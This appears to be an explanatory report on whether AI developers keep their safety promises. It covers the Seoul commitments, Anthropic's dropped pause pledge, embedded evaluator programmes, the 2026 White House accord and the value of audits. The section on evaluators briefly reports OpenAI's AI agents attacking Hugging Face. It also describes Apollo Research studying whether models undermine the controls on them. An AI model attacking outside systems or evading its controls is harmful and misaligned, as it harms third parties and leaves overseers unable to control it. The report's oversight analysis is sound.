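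Sixteen companies made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each agreed to publish, before a summit in France in early 2025, the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

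When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. That is a strict test, and a simpler one is whether a company published a safety framework at all. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists six organisations that had agreed to the commitments but still had not published a framework in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

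Anyone can check whether a company has a safety framework. Its promise not to deploy a model that exceeds a risk threshold is more important and much harder to check, because the company sets the threshold and usually measures the risk itself.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its commitments were conditional. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped this pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February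 2026.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
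- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

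The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them. The company will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

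Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what the promise was. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher capability levels, so it never had to pause. On that account, it openly revised the promise before it had to keep it. It would have broken the promise if it had kept training without the required safeguards while the promise was in force. Anthropic also says it always intended the policy to be a living document.

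But the pledge was valuable to outsiders mainly because it was supposed to hold when pausing would be expensive. If Anthropic could withdraw it because competitors were moving fast, it offered little protection when people most needed it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

Statements by Anthropic's staff also matter. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees told him that the policy bound the company. This is one person's recollection, but the post concedes that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Chen and Houser counted a message as a promise if it gave the reader reason to expect something. By that standard, Anthropic may have broken a promise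 even though it followed its written policy.

None of this shows that the pledge was insincere. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, which suggests that it took the policy seriously at least when the burden was manageable. To show that it never meant to pause, one would need evidence from 2023, such as internal messages about plans to drop the pledge once it became inconvenient. A change of policy more than two years later is weak evidence of what the company originally intended.

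Readers also have to keep up with the revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after Version 3.0.

### Letting evaluators in

In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

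Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

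The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Within two months, Anthropic had therefore largely done what it promised, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment without seeing the redacted evidence.

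OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

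Critics say this is much less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

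Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord, without mentioning what Altman had said on 12 September.

OpenAI has so far delivered part of what Altman promised. It is harder to say whether the company has broken the promise, because he does not seem to have set a deadline. Without one, a promise can go unfulfilled for years with no clear date on which it was broken, and OpenAI can still describe the current programme as a first step.

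### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

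The companies that signed the White House's AI accord left themselves a lot of discretion. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the text, which has outsiders assess whether controls "are operating as intended", so a company with modest intentions can pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

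Readers also can't learn much from the signatures about which company will comply, because all six signed the same text. Similarly, nearly every Sender in Ismayilov and Potters' experiment promised when asked. This finding applies to companies better than most of the others do, because it doesn't depend on a company's motives.

Officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027 as well.

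The accord therefore became easier to check two months after the companies signed it. After 31 December, anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, and which one. The board review is a weaker commitment, because a company can miss the date and still say it aimed to meet it.

### Which cues carry over?

**Length and polish** were poor guides to honesty in the laboratory, and they are likely to be worse guides for companies, whose professional writers and lawyers polish nearly all their assurances. A long policy may contain more promises, more exceptions or more background, so the number of specific acts a company promises is more useful than the policy's length.

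On *Golden Balls*, explicit promises were a somewhat better sign of cooperation than vaguer ones that were open to reinterpretation, perhaps because people dislike telling outright lies. That dislike may restrain an executive who makes a promise in her own name, but it has less force when one group of people writes the promise and another decides whether to keep it.

A cautious company may also hedge because it is honest. Anthropic said it wanted more realistic commitments, and a company that calls its goals nonbinding is at least not misleading anyone about them. Hedged wording is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, but it reduces what readers can hold the company to. Readers should treat "will aim to" as a statement of present plans, whether or not they think the company is honest.

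With companies, as in the games, the important question is whether a condition provides an excuse for breaking the promise. "We will add safeguards if a model passes this test" is fairly strong if an outsider runs the test and publishes the result. It is weaker if the company decides whether the model has passed. Anthropic's experience suggests that even a company trying to apply such a threshold may be unable to tell whether a model has reached it.

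An exception for competition is more troubling. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that fails a safety test unless a rival is about to release a similar one. The developer will be most tempted to skip the delay when a rival is close behind, but that is also when the exception applies, so even a sincere promise may not delay the release.

Mentions of money, Chen and Houser's most striking cue, should not be used to judge spending pledges without new evidence. Their Senders wrote about what the players could earn, whereas a company pledging to spend money on safety is writing about its own costs. One suggested explanation of the original result, that selfish people like to write about money, also makes little sense for a figure approved by a finance department.

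Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A reader who applied the money cue would trust this pledge less than a vague promise to "invest heavily in safety". Yet the sum and the period make the pledge easier to check, provided the companies say what counts as safety spending and whether it includes money they would have spent anyway. To find out whether pledges that name a sum are less reliable, researchers would have to collect many pledges with and without sums, record what the companies did, and compare the two groups.

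### Checking what companies do

If readers can tell little from the text about whether a company will keep its promise, they can ask for promises that are easier to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also suggest that companies report on what they have done, for example six months after signing. In their study, two researchers working from the same material initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December would leave little room for such disagreement.

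Penalties can also give a selfish company a reason to keep its word. In Bradley's token game, a Sender who chooses Right earns 12 tokens more than one who chooses Left. Suppose an auditor has probability q of catching a Sender who chooses Right, and fines her F tokens if he does. She does better on average with Left if q × F is greater than 12. If the auditor catches half of defectors, the fine has to exceed 24 tokens, and if he catches one in ten, it has to exceed 120. With a large enough fine, the promise is self-committing, and the Receiver no longer has to judge whether the Sender is honest.

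The accord has no fine, so a company that ignores it mainly risks its reputation. Existing law might penalize the company in some cases. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a published assurance that misled consumers might count as such a practice.

Illinois's SB 315 requires covered developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. A developer can't escape these audits by revising its own policy, as it could with a voluntary pledge, and a missed audit is easy to spot because one is due every year. How strongly the law deters developers from breaking their promises will depend on how often auditors find violations and what happens when they do.

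One objection is the cost. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take six people four months to investigate four questions at one company. Large developers can afford that, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that smaller firms may be unable to take part if assessments are too expensive. She suggests matching the requirements to the risk. A company that only adapts another company's model for customer service would then face a much lighter audit than one training the most capable models.

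The other objection is that an audit may not be worth much. Desai criticises the White House accord for not defining who is qualified to conduct an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. A developer could hire a firm that helped to design its safeguards, or limit the audit to questions it expects to pass, and customers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. The problem Desai describes is real, although her company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

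The value of an audit depends heavily on how often it passes companies that broke their promises. Suppose 60 percent of companies keep a certain promise, and 95 percent of those pass the audit. If half of the companies that broke the promise also pass, passing raises the probability that a company kept it from 60 to only 74 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, so this audit would be no more informative than the freely written promises in Bogliacino and colleagues' die game. If only a tenth of the companies that broke the promise pass, passing raises the probability to 93 percent.

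Commercial ties between auditors and developers are one reason a bad company might pass an evaluation. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But it will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and Tom's Guide reports that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Developers also choose their own evaluators under the current voluntary arrangements, so an evaluator who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient.

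Restrictions on publication are another problem, which the new agreements partly remedy. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore look at what the assessors could not check as well as what they found.
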